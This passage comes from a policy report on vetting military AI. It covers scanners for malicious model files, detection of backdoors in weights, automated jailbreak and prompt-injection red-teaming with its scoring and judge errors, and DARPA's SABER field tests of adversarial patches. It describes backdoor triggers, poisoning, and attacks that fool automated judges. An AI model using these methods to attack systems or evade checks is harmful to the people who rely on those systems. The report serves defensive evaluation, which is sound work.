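Longer denylists would help with the first problem, but someone has to keep them current, which is harder on a network with no internet connection. They would also cause more false alarms, because harmless models use some of the same functions. Hugging Face had labelled 21 harmless models in PickleBench, mostly YOLO object detectors, as "unsafe", and ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling also flagged all 21.

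One alternative is to run the model in isolation and watch what it does to the computer. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, works this way and raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless files. It missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones, but 23 of those only did something harmless when they ran, such as printing a message. Nine more needed Windows or other software that the test machine lacked. The method can't catch code that waits for a particular date or input, so it works best alongside an ordinary scanner.

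DITTO instead uses a language model to judge whether the suspicious steps look like normal loading. It caught all 92 malicious files in PickleBench and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones out of 959. But with a different language model, it missed 24 malicious files. An attacker could also plant text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO withstood a preliminary test of this, but that is weak evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker.

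### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. Suppose a repository holds one million files, 100 of them malicious, and a scanner detects 95% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would catch 95 malicious files, miss five, and flag 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than one in 100 of its 10,094 alerts would be real, and reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take one person about 42 working weeks.

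A perfect detection rate would add only five real alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help more, reducing the total to about 1,095 alerts, of which roughly one in 12 would be real.

Measurements from Hugging Face resemble the example. Ali and Case ran the four free scanners on 10,000 models. Together the scanners flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious. ModelShield found five of the eight.

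A military office that scans 50 models has an easier job. At ModelScan's 6% false-alarm rate on the 336 files, it would get about three false alarms, few enough to inspect by hand. Its greater worry is an attacker who tests a file against the free scanners, which anyone can download, before releasing it. A foreign intelligence service targeting one weapons programme would surely do this, so a detection rate measured on public uploads is a poor guide to whether a scanner would catch its file.

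### What a clean scan leaves open

A file can pass all these checks and still contain a sabotaged model. A backdoor is in the weights and stays hidden until its trigger appears, such as a certain marking in an image or phrase in a prompt. A scanner has no forbidden instruction to find, and storing the weights as safetensors does not remove the backdoor.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, for example by adding mislabelled pictures that contain the trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that no single organization can practically vet all the public data and pre-trained models it relies on. The report covers a research programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models.

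The programme's teams relied on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has other models for comparison, but in large models the signs of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off a backdoor. It was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions, but it takes far more computing power.

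Neither method works well on large language models, because the number of possible text inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the direction of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues call the traditional methods obsolete for these models. Detection is more promising for smaller perception models, although a detector that works on one type of AI often fails on another.

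Detectors also find triggers that nobody planted. A model that has seen cows only on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut as if it were a deliberate backdoor. Finding a trigger is therefore useful, but it doesn't prove sabotage. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem, so an agency that finds one may do better to discard the model.

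Newer work on language models has had some success under narrow conditions. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested a statistic that compares the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. The original version wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their developers had trained them at a different speed from the models used to set the threshold. A corrected version removed both false alarms and still caught every backdoored model in that run, but its threshold for the Qwen family of models was based on a single clean example. A defence buyer rarely knows exactly how a supplier trained a model, so false alarms of this kind would be hard to rule out.

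Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorize training examples. It prompts a model to produce text, then finds and ranks repeated fragments that might be part of a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and notes that the scanner focuses on fixed triggers and comes with no guarantee. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked the memorization premise on a model with a planted backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to it. The check covered one backdoor and only part of Microsoft's method, but it suggests that a tester could need a great many samples.

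### Signatures and models from public repositories

A clean scan also can't confirm where a model came from, but a digital signature can help. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. This check would reveal whether an intruder had swapped the model on a server, but not whether the publisher had trained it on poisoned data, knowingly or not. The buyer also needs to know whose key it is, because a fraudster can sign a fake model with their own key.

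Models that contractors adapt from public ones are harder to trace. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the original publisher's signature doesn't cover the new file. The contractor has to sign the result and keep a record of the original model, the new training data and the changes. Adapting a model can also bring back the risk of malicious code. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with a pickle file of training settings, although the original developers had released the models as safetensors.

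Congress has encouraged the Defense Department to keep better records. A statement accompanying the 2026 defence act suggests that the department's policies on software bills of materials should also apply to AI "where feasible". Courtney proposes a standard version for AI with seven parts:

- a description of the model, including whether the developer started from a pre-trained one
- a description of the training and test data
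- a history of how the developer trained the model
- a list of pre-trained components, with their origins and licences
- a list of the software that the model depends on
- the results of adversarial security tests
- the government's rights to each component

The list of pre-trained components would also serve a legal purpose, since some popular public models have licences that prohibit commercial or government use. The full document would accompany the model from one military service to another. It would still rely largely on what the developer reports, because a scanner can't reconstruct a model's training history from the finished file.

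This is a proposal, and it is unconfirmed whether any service already requires such a document for models from public repositories. The same plan would certify low-risk systems, such as office chatbots, within 72 hours based on automated security scans and performance tests. Targeting systems and autonomous weapons would need a much more detailed case for their safety. Certification would therefore rely most on scans for office systems, many of which run on language models, the type of model in which backdoors are hardest to find.

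## Automated attacks on language models and what their scores show

Automated red-teaming tools attack a running language model and usually summarize the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge scores as making the system fail. The rate depends not only on the model but also on the attacks, the number of tries and the accuracy of the judge.

### The attack loop

Suppose an Army office wants to know whether its logistics chatbot will reveal a convoy's route to a user who has no right to see it. An automated tool would go through these steps:

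1. The tester chooses a forbidden outcome, which here is revealing the route.
2. The tool selects or writes an attack.
3. The tool sends the attack to the chatbot and collects the reply.
4. A judge, usually another program, decides whether the attack succeeded.
5. If the attack failed, some tools revise it in light of the reply and try again.
6. The tool records the attack, the reply and the verdict.

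Some attacks disguise a request as fiction or role-play, some encode it so that a filter won't recognize it, and some approach the goal gradually over several messages. Others use prompt injection.

*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) describes a free tool of this sort from the University of Oulu in Finland. One language model helps write the attacks and another judges the replies. The team demonstrated the tool with an attack that hides the user's intentions over several messages. Earlier researchers had written 560 versions of this attack, and the team chose templates for 25 test cases because running hundreds isn't always practical. All nine language models tested were vulnerable to some degree. The judge was right 92% of the time, or about two wrong verdicts in a test of 25. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the tool lets testers repeat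 a test as often as their resources allow.

Some tools draw their attacks from a fixed library. Garak, a free scanner that NVIDIA supports, works mostly this way. Every model gets the same test, which makes it easy to compare two versions of a model. But a developer can train a model to refuse the attacks in a public library without making it much safer against new ones, which a real adversary would also try.

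Other tools use an attacker that reads each reply and adapts its next attempt, as a person would. This is more realistic but harder to repeat exactly, and it can take more skill to set up. PyRIT, a free toolkit from Microsoft, automates more of the attacker's work than Garak does, but Lempinen and colleagues note that it requires a lot of careful prompt writing and doesn't produce a formal report.

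### Testing the model or the whole system

A military chatbot is usually more than a model. It may search stored documents, operate other software and give different users different permissions. In a model test, testers send text straight to the model, whereas in a system test they attack the chatbot as it will be used, including all of these parts.

The two tests can give opposite results. The model in the convoy example might refuse every direct request but reveal the route when it summarizes a document that contains hidden instructions. Or the model might be easy to trick, but the attacker gains nothing because the chatbot can't open the convoy schedule on that user's account. Sinha and colleagues argue that, in general, safe components can combine into a vulnerable system, and that a system can be secure despite insecure components if it has the right controls around them.

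In a system test, the judge also needs a record of what the agent did. An agent could send the schedule to the wrong person and then write a refusal, and a judge that reads only the reply would count this as a failed attack.

Most AI red-teaming concentrates on the model, as Majumdar and colleagues complain, but practice varies. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found 13 ways their instructions differed. The targets ranged from simple chat interfaces to deployed agents, and the testers ranged from members of the public to licensed professionals. Some instructions covered a single risk, while others covered any harmful behaviour. A buyer therefore needs to check what the testers attacked, because a good result for a public model is weak evidence about the system a contractor builds from it.

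### What the attack success rate measures

In its simplest form, the attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts. If the judge marks 20 of 1,000 attempts as successful, the rate is 2%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper from Microsoft, that researchers often give each forbidden request many tries and count the request as a success if any try works. This can make the published success rate much higher than the rate per try. If each try has a 2% chance of success, 50 independent tries will succeed at least once about 64% of the time, because the chance that all 50 fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

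| Chance of success per try | At least one success in 50 tries | In 392 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 32% | 63% |
| 1% | 39% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack method and 31% for an older one. The 89% figure was based on the best of 392 replies to each request, while the 31% figure was based on only one reply. This comparison was too unfair to show which method was better.

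The rate a buyer should ask for depends on how many tries an adversary can make. The single-try rate suits a system that locks people out after one suspicious message. A rate measured over many tries suits a system whose adversary has weeks of access, or a private copy of the same public model to practise on, and can try thousands of times.

The calculation in the table assumes that every request has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. An average of 2% could come from one request in 50 that always works and 49 that never do, in which case extra tries wouldn't help the attacker. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied how random a model's replies were, the average single-try rate stayed near 20% over most of the range. But at more random settings, more requests had a small chance of working, so the share that worked at least once in 49 tries rose. A buyer therefore needs the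 results for each request as well as the average.

Simply repeating a request is a strong attack. The Microsoft team sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study tried 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. The best scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two teams used different judges and the Microsoft team used a setting that made replies very random, which an outside user might not be able to choose. Still, a vendor that advertises sophisticated attacks should show that they beat repetition with the same number of tries.

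A model with a score of zero may still be vulnerable. If a tool makes 1,000 independent tries and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 tries would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The 0.3% limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test, so 1,000 failed role-play attacks don't show how the model would respond to instructions hidden in documents.

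Many tests are much smaller. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) used Garak to try 35 probes, or attack templates, in seven categories, running each probe three times on each model. The category for output that can hijack a computer terminal had two probes. If each probe sends one prompt, each model faced six attempts in that category, and a model that resisted all six could still have a true failure rate of 39%.

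The forbidden requests may also not match what the buyer wants to prevent. The 160 requests that the Microsoft team reused were supposed to violate AI companies' policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The team judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were fine. General-purpose libraries of requests probably fit military work even less well. A munitions office may need its chatbot to discuss explosives, so a refusal that earns a good safety score could be a fault for that office.

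A high attack success rate can also be misleading. According to *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025), the successful attacks may be very similar, in which case the rate overstates how vulnerable the model is. For example, 40 successful attacks could all exploit the same weakness with different wording.

### How judge errors distort the score

Suppose a judge correctly flags 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe replies. If a tool makes 10,000 attempts against a model whose true failure rate is 1%, 100 attempts succeed. The judge flags 90 of those, along with 198 of the 9,900 safe replies. The tool therefore reports 288 successes, a rate of 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of them are false.

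Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relationship:

reported rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of safe replies flagged × (1 − true rate))

A buyer who knows both of the judge's error rates can calculate the true rate from the reported one, but when failures are rare, a small mistake in those error rates changes the result a lot. In the example, a reported rate of 2.9% corresponds to a true rate of 1%. If the judge flagged 1.5% of safe replies instead of 2%, the true rate would be about 1.6%, and if it flagged 2.5%, the true rate would be about 0.4%.

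The same judge can also overstate one model's failure rate more than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's replies correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, it reports a failure rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. In practice, researchers found that their judges often mistook a distinctive safe reply from Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

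In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), Erez, Hofman and colleagues, from Fujitsu's European research arm, measured how much the choice of judge affects Garak's scores. They ran 25 categories of attack against three language models and scored about 23,000 replies twice, once with Garak's default judges and once with a language model. Most of Garak's judges follow fixed rules, such as looking for phrases that usually signal a refusal. The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six categories.

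To see which verdicts were better, the team had another language model, GPT-5.2, check the replies in those 22 categories. The default judges agreed with it 72% of the time and the language-model judge 89%. For requests to write malware, the default judges agreed only 21% of the time. They did better than the language-model judge in four categories, including one that tests whether a model repeats text from its training data, perhaps because matching exact words is enough there. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, so the reference is itself imperfect.

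Erez and colleagues estimate that uncertainty about the judge could move a category's score by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. Using a language-model judge in every category improved the judging and added only $5.25 to a scan that otherwise cost about $15.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers in Munich and Montreal, checked automated judges against human ratings. The researchers attacked four models with five methods and collected human ratings for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of these replies, or 22%, as harmful. Four other automated judges did only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies.

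That test was unusually hard because one automated judge had already mislabeled every harmless reply in it as harmful. Automated judges would probably do better on ordinary replies. The study also doesn't measure how many real failures the judges miss, since nobody rated the replies that the first judge had labeled harmless. The study is much better evidence that reported success rates can be too high than that automated judges are useless.

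An adaptive attacker can make false alarms worse, because a tool that keeps revising an attack until the judge reports success may find a way to fool the judge instead of the model. In the same study, human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks were revised further. In one comparison, a method that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

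Adding more judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. The Munich and Montreal researchers found types of request on which nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict. In the Fujitsu study, a majority vote among three language models was slightly less accurate than the best of the three alone.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 596 replies and then tried to fool the judges. Simple tricks changed the verdicts of general chat models at least 57% of the time and those of a classifier trained for the job at most 6.7% of the time. A stronger attack also fooled the classifier. The paper recommends reporting a judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that are real failures) and recall (the share of real failures it flags).

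These three studies tested free scanners and published judges. The judges in commercial products from companies such as HiddenLayer and F5 may be better, but a buyer can't assume so without figures. To get them, the buyer could ask the vendor to have people label a random sample of replies from the buyer's own system. The sample needs to include replies that the judge passed, because otherwise it won't reveal the failures the judge missed.

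### What coverage claims show

A test's coverage is the share of attacks it has tried, out of all those an adversary could realistically use. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because nobody has a complete list of those attacks. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that red teams instead organize their work around published lists of categories.

Two of the lists come from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. ATT&CK describes how intruders break into ordinary computer networks and what they do once inside, while ATLAS covers attacks on AI. OWASP, a software-security group, publishes a list of ten major risks for applications that use language models.

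*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes how a red team can combine the two MITRE lists. The team might take prompt injection and the misuse of an agent's tools from ATLAS, and add stolen passwords and data theft from ATT&CK. This would test a whole intrusion, which is closer to what a military network faces than a series of separate prompts.

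Software can also attach the categories. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era: From Weeks to Hours* (2026) presents a system that maps each finding to ATLAS, the OWASP list and NIST's risk framework. The system attacks both language models and other machine-learning models, such as image classifiers, although the paper's main case study is a language model, Meta's Llama Scout. The labels help a buyer sort the findings, but they don't show how thoroughly the system tested the categories where it found nothing.

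Garak has 33 categories, most of them with one to five probes, according to *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025). The "misleading" category has only one probe, though a probe can send many prompts. In the Fujitsu study, Garak's default judge agreed with the reference on 2% of the replies in that category. A report could therefore tick off the category based on one probe and a judge that was almost always wrong.

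NVIDIA has claimed that Garak can test many scenarios quickly, "far exceeding the coverage possible with manual methods". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this claim but gives the company 0% for open-ended red-teaming by outsiders. The reviewers explained that Garak catalogues known types of weakness, whereas they wanted qualified experts to look for risks that nobody had considered. Garak can send far more prompts than a person could, but it can't generate new kinds of attack.

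Kennedy and colleagues report the criticism that popular lists of AI threats are too broad to apply directly to most systems, because each system has its own users and setting. For example, "data leakage" is on Congress's list, but the Army office would have to turn it into a specific test, such as whether a driver in one unit can get another unit's route. Another gap, Majumdar and colleagues note, is that most AI red-teaming is still in English, which a foreign adversary might not use.

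A vendor could make its coverage claims much more informative by stating, for each category, how many distinct attacks it tried, how many times it tried each one and in which languages. The buyer also needs to know whether the attacker adapted and whether the target was the model or the whole system.

### What automation does well

The vendors' main selling point is speed, which suits the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models. An office could also afford to run a scan whenever a model changed, since the scans in the Fujitsu study cost about $20 each even with the better judges.

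Automated tests are also easy to repeat. In regression testing, a tester reruns old attacks after every update to check that earlier weaknesses haven't returned. A fixed library of attacks works well for this, since the goal is to detect changes rather than find new weaknesses. When the tester compares two runs, errors that affect both equally matter less. But if an update changes how the model words its refusals, the judge's error rate may also change, and the model can seem safer or less safe when only its style is different. Reading a sample of replies from both versions would help catch this.

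Finding even one failure can be valuable. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", which shows that a bad outcome is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. If a tool gets the chatbot to reveal the convoy's route, a person can confirm the failure by reading the exchange in a few minutes. That finding doesn't depend on the judge's error rate or the choice of denominator.

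The buyer needs the full record of attacks, replies and settings to do this, and also to recalculate a score. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the available logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

### Simulating a hostile state

An automated prompt attack simulates only an outsider typing prompts into a model. A foreign intelligence service could also recruit an employee, break into a supplier or exploit a software flaw that nobody else knows about.

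*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the field published in July 2026, draws on interviews and a workshop with industry leaders, officials and other experts. It grades attackers by capability. It reports that commercial red teams can generally be hired, though often at high cost, to simulate persistent criminal or other non-state groups (OC3) and some leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4), but that no commercial service can fully simulate a highly resourced state (OC5).

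They are discussing attacks on AI companies, including the theft of model weights and the sabotage of important computing work. The limit applies even more strongly to a tool that only sends prompts, and it is serious for military buyers, whose most important adversaries are states.

The finding is an expert judgement, and some of the experts have a commercial interest. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI companies and governments and could gain from demand for tougher tests. Another works for Palo Alto Networks, which bought Protect AI. The authors disclose Irregular's interest, and RAND, the research institute that employs several of them, had independent reviewers look for bias. The claim is also somewhat more believable because it involves admitting that existing services, presumably including Irregular's, fall short.

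Part of the difficulty is that few people have the right mix of skills. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), ordinary cyber red teams are good at breaking into networks but usually lack experience in attacking machine learning, while machine-learning security specialists may not know how state hackers operate. The paper proposes that the US government run its own red-team exercises against leading AI companies, through the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security or the intelligence agencies. A government team could use secret intelligence about how real adversaries work, which a commercial vendor normally can't.

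Customers add to the problem when they give a red team too little money or forbid the most realistic attacks. To compensate, Gekker and colleagues recommend giving testers a head start, such as an employee's login, physical access to a building and detailed knowledge of the system, so that the exercise begins where a state attacker's preparations would have ended. No common standard exists for exercises at this level, so a military office that wants such an exercise has to set the terms itself, including how quickly the developer must fix what the testers find. Gekker and colleagues suggest, as an example, two weeks for urgent flaws and four for high-priority ones, followed by another test to check the repairs.

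## Whether the tools fit military cameras, radar and other sensors

A typical commercial testing tool sends a model text, a table or an ordinary image through a software interface, and the model sends back an answer. A military perception model can be much harder to reach. On an uncrewed vehicle, it takes in a continuous stream of data from several sensors, and its output goes to other software that steers the vehicle or follows a target.

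RACER is an off-road driving programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Defense Department. *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* (Tom's Hardware) reports that four RACER vehicles crossed rolling country and detected simulated enemies on their own at Fort Knox, Kentucky, though a person had to approve any attack. *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026) describes the programme's main product as a set of algorithms, datasets and neural networks that can run on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors. A weakness in this shared software could affect every vehicle that uses it.

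A commercial tool could send altered photographs to an image model from a vehicle like this to find out quickly whether the model has any weakness. But the tool would alter the pixels directly, whereas an enemy normally has to alter something in front of the camera or break into the system first.

### What a realistic test involves

One well-known attack on image models uses an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes a model miss an object or mistake it for something else. A researcher in a laboratory can paste the patch into a digital image in exactly the right colours, but in the field somebody has to print it and put it in place, and the camera may not get a clear view. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), which invited companies to bid for red-teaming research, lists view angle, lighting, weather and glare among the things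 that could weaken a patch. It suggests that bidders might offer glare-resistant printing material.

Which attacks work also depends on the type of sensor. A thermal camera records heat instead of colour, so an ordinary printed pattern may barely show up on it. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar does so with radio waves. An attack on either may need a specially shaped object or a transmitter. A red team that only edits image files can't tell which of these attacks would work outdoors.

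A patch that works in close-up photographs could fail at longer range because it would span too few pixels to show a fine pattern. For example, if a camera has a 60-degree field of view and produces images 1,920 pixels wide, a patch one metre wide would span about 55 pixels at 30 metres but only about six at 275 metres, roughly the distance to a simulated rocket's target at Fort Knox. A zoom lens would change these numbers, so the tester needs to know which lens the vehicle carries.

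A test also has to follow the target over time. Suppose a camera model processes ten frames a second while a truck approaches for ten seconds, and an attack fools the model in 60 of the 100 frames. The attack success rate is 60% however those failures are distributed, but their timing affects whether the system can track the truck. If the failures are scattered, the tracking software still gets a correct detection every few frames and may never lose the truck. If they come in one block, the model misses the truck for six seconds, long enough for it to travel 60 metres at 36 kilometres an hour.

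Even a long gap in tracking may not affect the mission, because a drone might find the truck again on its next pass or an operator watching the video might notice it. But a brief error could be serious if it makes a ground vehicle stop in the open. A military test therefore needs to measure outcomes such as the vehicle's speed or the share of missions it completes, as well as errors in single images.

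### When two sensors watch the same target

A second sensor can make an attack harder, but the benefit is hard to calculate from separate tests of each sensor. Suppose an attack fools a camera model in 60% of frames and a thermal model in 10%. If the failures are independent, it fools both in 6% of frames (0.6 × 0.1). Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

| How the failures overlap | Both models fooled | At least one model fooled |
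|---|---|---|
| Never in the same frame | 0% | 70% |
| Independently | 6% | 64% |
| Every thermal failure coincides with a camera failure | 10% | 60% |

The relevant column depends on how the system combines its sensors. An attacker who wants to hide a truck has to fool both models if the system reports a target when either one detects it, but only one model if the system requires them to agree. Requiring agreement can therefore make hiding slightly easier than it would be with a single sensor, although it may also reduce false alarms.

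The failures may not be independent, because they can share a cause. Thick fog can weaken both sensors, and distance leaves both models with less detail. The models may also have been trained on recordings made on the same few days, which could give them similar gaps.

Distance alone can raise the 6% figure. Suppose half the frames come from close range, where the attack fools the camera model 90% of the time and the thermal model 20%. In the other half, at long range, the rates are 30% and 0%. The averages are still 60% and 10%. Even if the failures are independent at each range, the attack fools both models in 18% of the close frames and none of the distant ones, or 9% overall. If the thermal model's rates were swapped, so that it failed only at long range, the overall figure would be 3%.

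Some systems feed the data from both sensors into a single model, so there are no separate success rates to multiply and the tester has to attack the combined system. A company considering a bid for DARPA's research asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough. DARPA answered in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team would need to consider effects on multiple sensors.

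### SABER's field exercises

SABER is DARPA's programme to build a model AI red team for battlefield systems. DARPA invited bids in March 2025 and planned a two-year programme. Its premise is that the risks in military operations "remain largely unknown" (DARPA, *SABER*) because researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in simulations or controlled settings. The programme focuses on ground and air systems that the military could deploy within one to three years.

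The lab results could overstate or understate how well attacks would work in battle. DARPA treats them as an upper limit, because lab researchers often know the model's weights and control its inputs completely. But Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the SABER programme, observes in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) that nobody has yet combined physical attacks, attacks on AI, hacking and electronic warfare in the way that battlefield red-teaming needs. A combination might do more damage than any of them did alone in a lab.

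An earlier DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which has ended, worked mainly on defences against adversarial examples and on tools for evaluating them. DARPA told bidders that SABER, by contrast, would assess vulnerabilities and was "not interested in defense", although the red team will share what it learns with the teams that supply the vehicles. GARD supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library of attacks and defences. On one slide, Bastian cites this library and also says that no adequate tools exist for red-teaming AI in the field.

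SABER has two exercises, one on the ground and one in the air. The table follows Bastian's description of them.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System under attack | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous rotary-wing drone |
| Sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar and a measure of vegetation | Optical, with thermal optional |
| Light | Surroundings and the vehicle's own | Surroundings only |
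| Movement | Constrained, in two dimensions | Unconstrained, in three dimensions |
| Where attacks can reach it | Along predictable paths | From any direction |
| Red team's goal | Reduce average speed | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. In the other three, it also uses tools that SABER's contractors have developed. DARPA told bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point, New York.

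The contractors develop attacks and help use them in the field. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the damage, while other research teams supply the vehicles. Contractors therefore don't evaluate their own attacks, which should make the results more trustworthy than a vendor's own report.

The red team starts without passwords, model weights or hidden ways into the sensors. It has to gain access as part of the attack, perhaps by hacking a camera or placing a patch where the vehicle will pass. But DARPA also plans to vary how much the team knows, using four levels of access:

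- White-box access normally means that the team can see the model's design and weights.
- Gray-box access gives the team part of this information.
- Black-box access lets the team send inputs and see outputs, but not look inside.
- Hidden-box access presumably denies the team even that.

A military buyer could use the comparison to judge how well secrecy protects a model. If hidden-box attacks are nearly as effective as white-box ones, keeping the model secret does little to protect it. If they mostly fail, guarding the model's weights becomes more important. A commercial test through an ordinary software interface would usually have black-box access, so it would cover only one of the four levels.

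The red team may attack any part of the process that produces and runs a model, including the data for retraining it, although DARPA doesn't guarantee that a vehicle team will train on poisoned data. The attack must work through the AI, so the red team may corrupt a camera feed to make the model steer the wrong way but may not hack the steering directly. DARPA also plans to examine how easily a defender could notice the attacks. SABER doesn't cover language models.

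Two systems are a small sample of military AI, but Bastian argues that they differ enough from each other for the attack methods to work on new battlefield systems. This is plausible for other vehicles with cameras, but less plausible for the radar images that the Air Force's intelligence centre wanted CalypsoAI to test, since those come from a different type of radar and platform.

The known SABER contracts began on February 1, 2026. If the programme has kept to its published schedule, the first exercise began in June, and two of its four experiments had taken place by October. No results from the experiments are public.

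### How SABER scores an attack

SABER's score takes account of the mission, which an ordinary attack success rate doesn't. DARPA calls it AI Red Team Effectiveness, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of creating and delivering the attack, each scaled to between zero and one. The θ terms are weights that add up to one and reflect each factor's importance in a given setting. A higher ARTE means a more effective red team.

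Suppose a ground vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and an attack slows it to 10, so P is 0.5. If T is 0.4, C is 0.3 and the three weights are equal, the bottom of the fraction is 0.4 and ARTE is 2.5. DARPA expects ARTE to rise 40% above the baseline by the last experiment, or to 3.5 in this example. The red team could reach about 3.5 by slowing the vehicle to about 3 kilometres an hour, or by halving the time and cost of the attack without slowing the vehicle any further.

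Time and cost belong in the score because an enemy can use a cheap, quick attack more often. But readers will need P, T and C separately to know whether the red team found a more damaging attack or a cheaper one. The weights may also change between exercises, so a higher score for the drone wouldn't necessarily mean it was easier to attack than the ground vehicle.

### Who is doing the work

Three lead contractors are publicly known:

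- BAE Systems in Merrimack, New Hampshire, has a contract worth $3,888,370, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026).
- Lockheed Martin has one worth $4,699,075, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026). The work is at its Advanced Technology Laboratories in Cherry Hill, New Jersey, as reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).
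- Kitware, a software research company in Clifton Park, New York, has a $4 million contract to lead work on physical-world attacks. Kitware (2026) announced it in May and named Scientific Systems Company, which works on autonomous systems, as a member of its team.

None of the three DARPA contractors is a venture-backed AI security firm. BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin are large defence contractors, and Kitware is employee-owned. The list may be incomplete, because Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in March that DARPA might award more contracts, and a security firm could be working as a subcontractor. The three contracts total about $12.6 million, roughly an eighth of the $100 million that HiddenLayer announced in a single funding round.

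It is unconfirmed whether HiddenLayer or any similar firm tried to join. DARPA received 51 bids, according to HigherGov, and most of the bidders' names aren't public. The security rules may have deterred some young companies. DARPA required people at the field exercises to hold at least a SECRET clearance, and lead contractors to be able to store SECRET material before receiving an award. The absence of these firms is therefore only weak evidence about their technical ability.

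The award notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) says the government is paying BAE Systems' costs instead of a fixed price because the work is "non-commercial research" beyond the current state of the art and too uncertain to price accurately. If a commercial product could already do the job, DARPA would have had less reason to fund this research. Some of the wording may be routine, though, since the notice also cites a policy that approves this type of payment for all of DARPA's research contracts.

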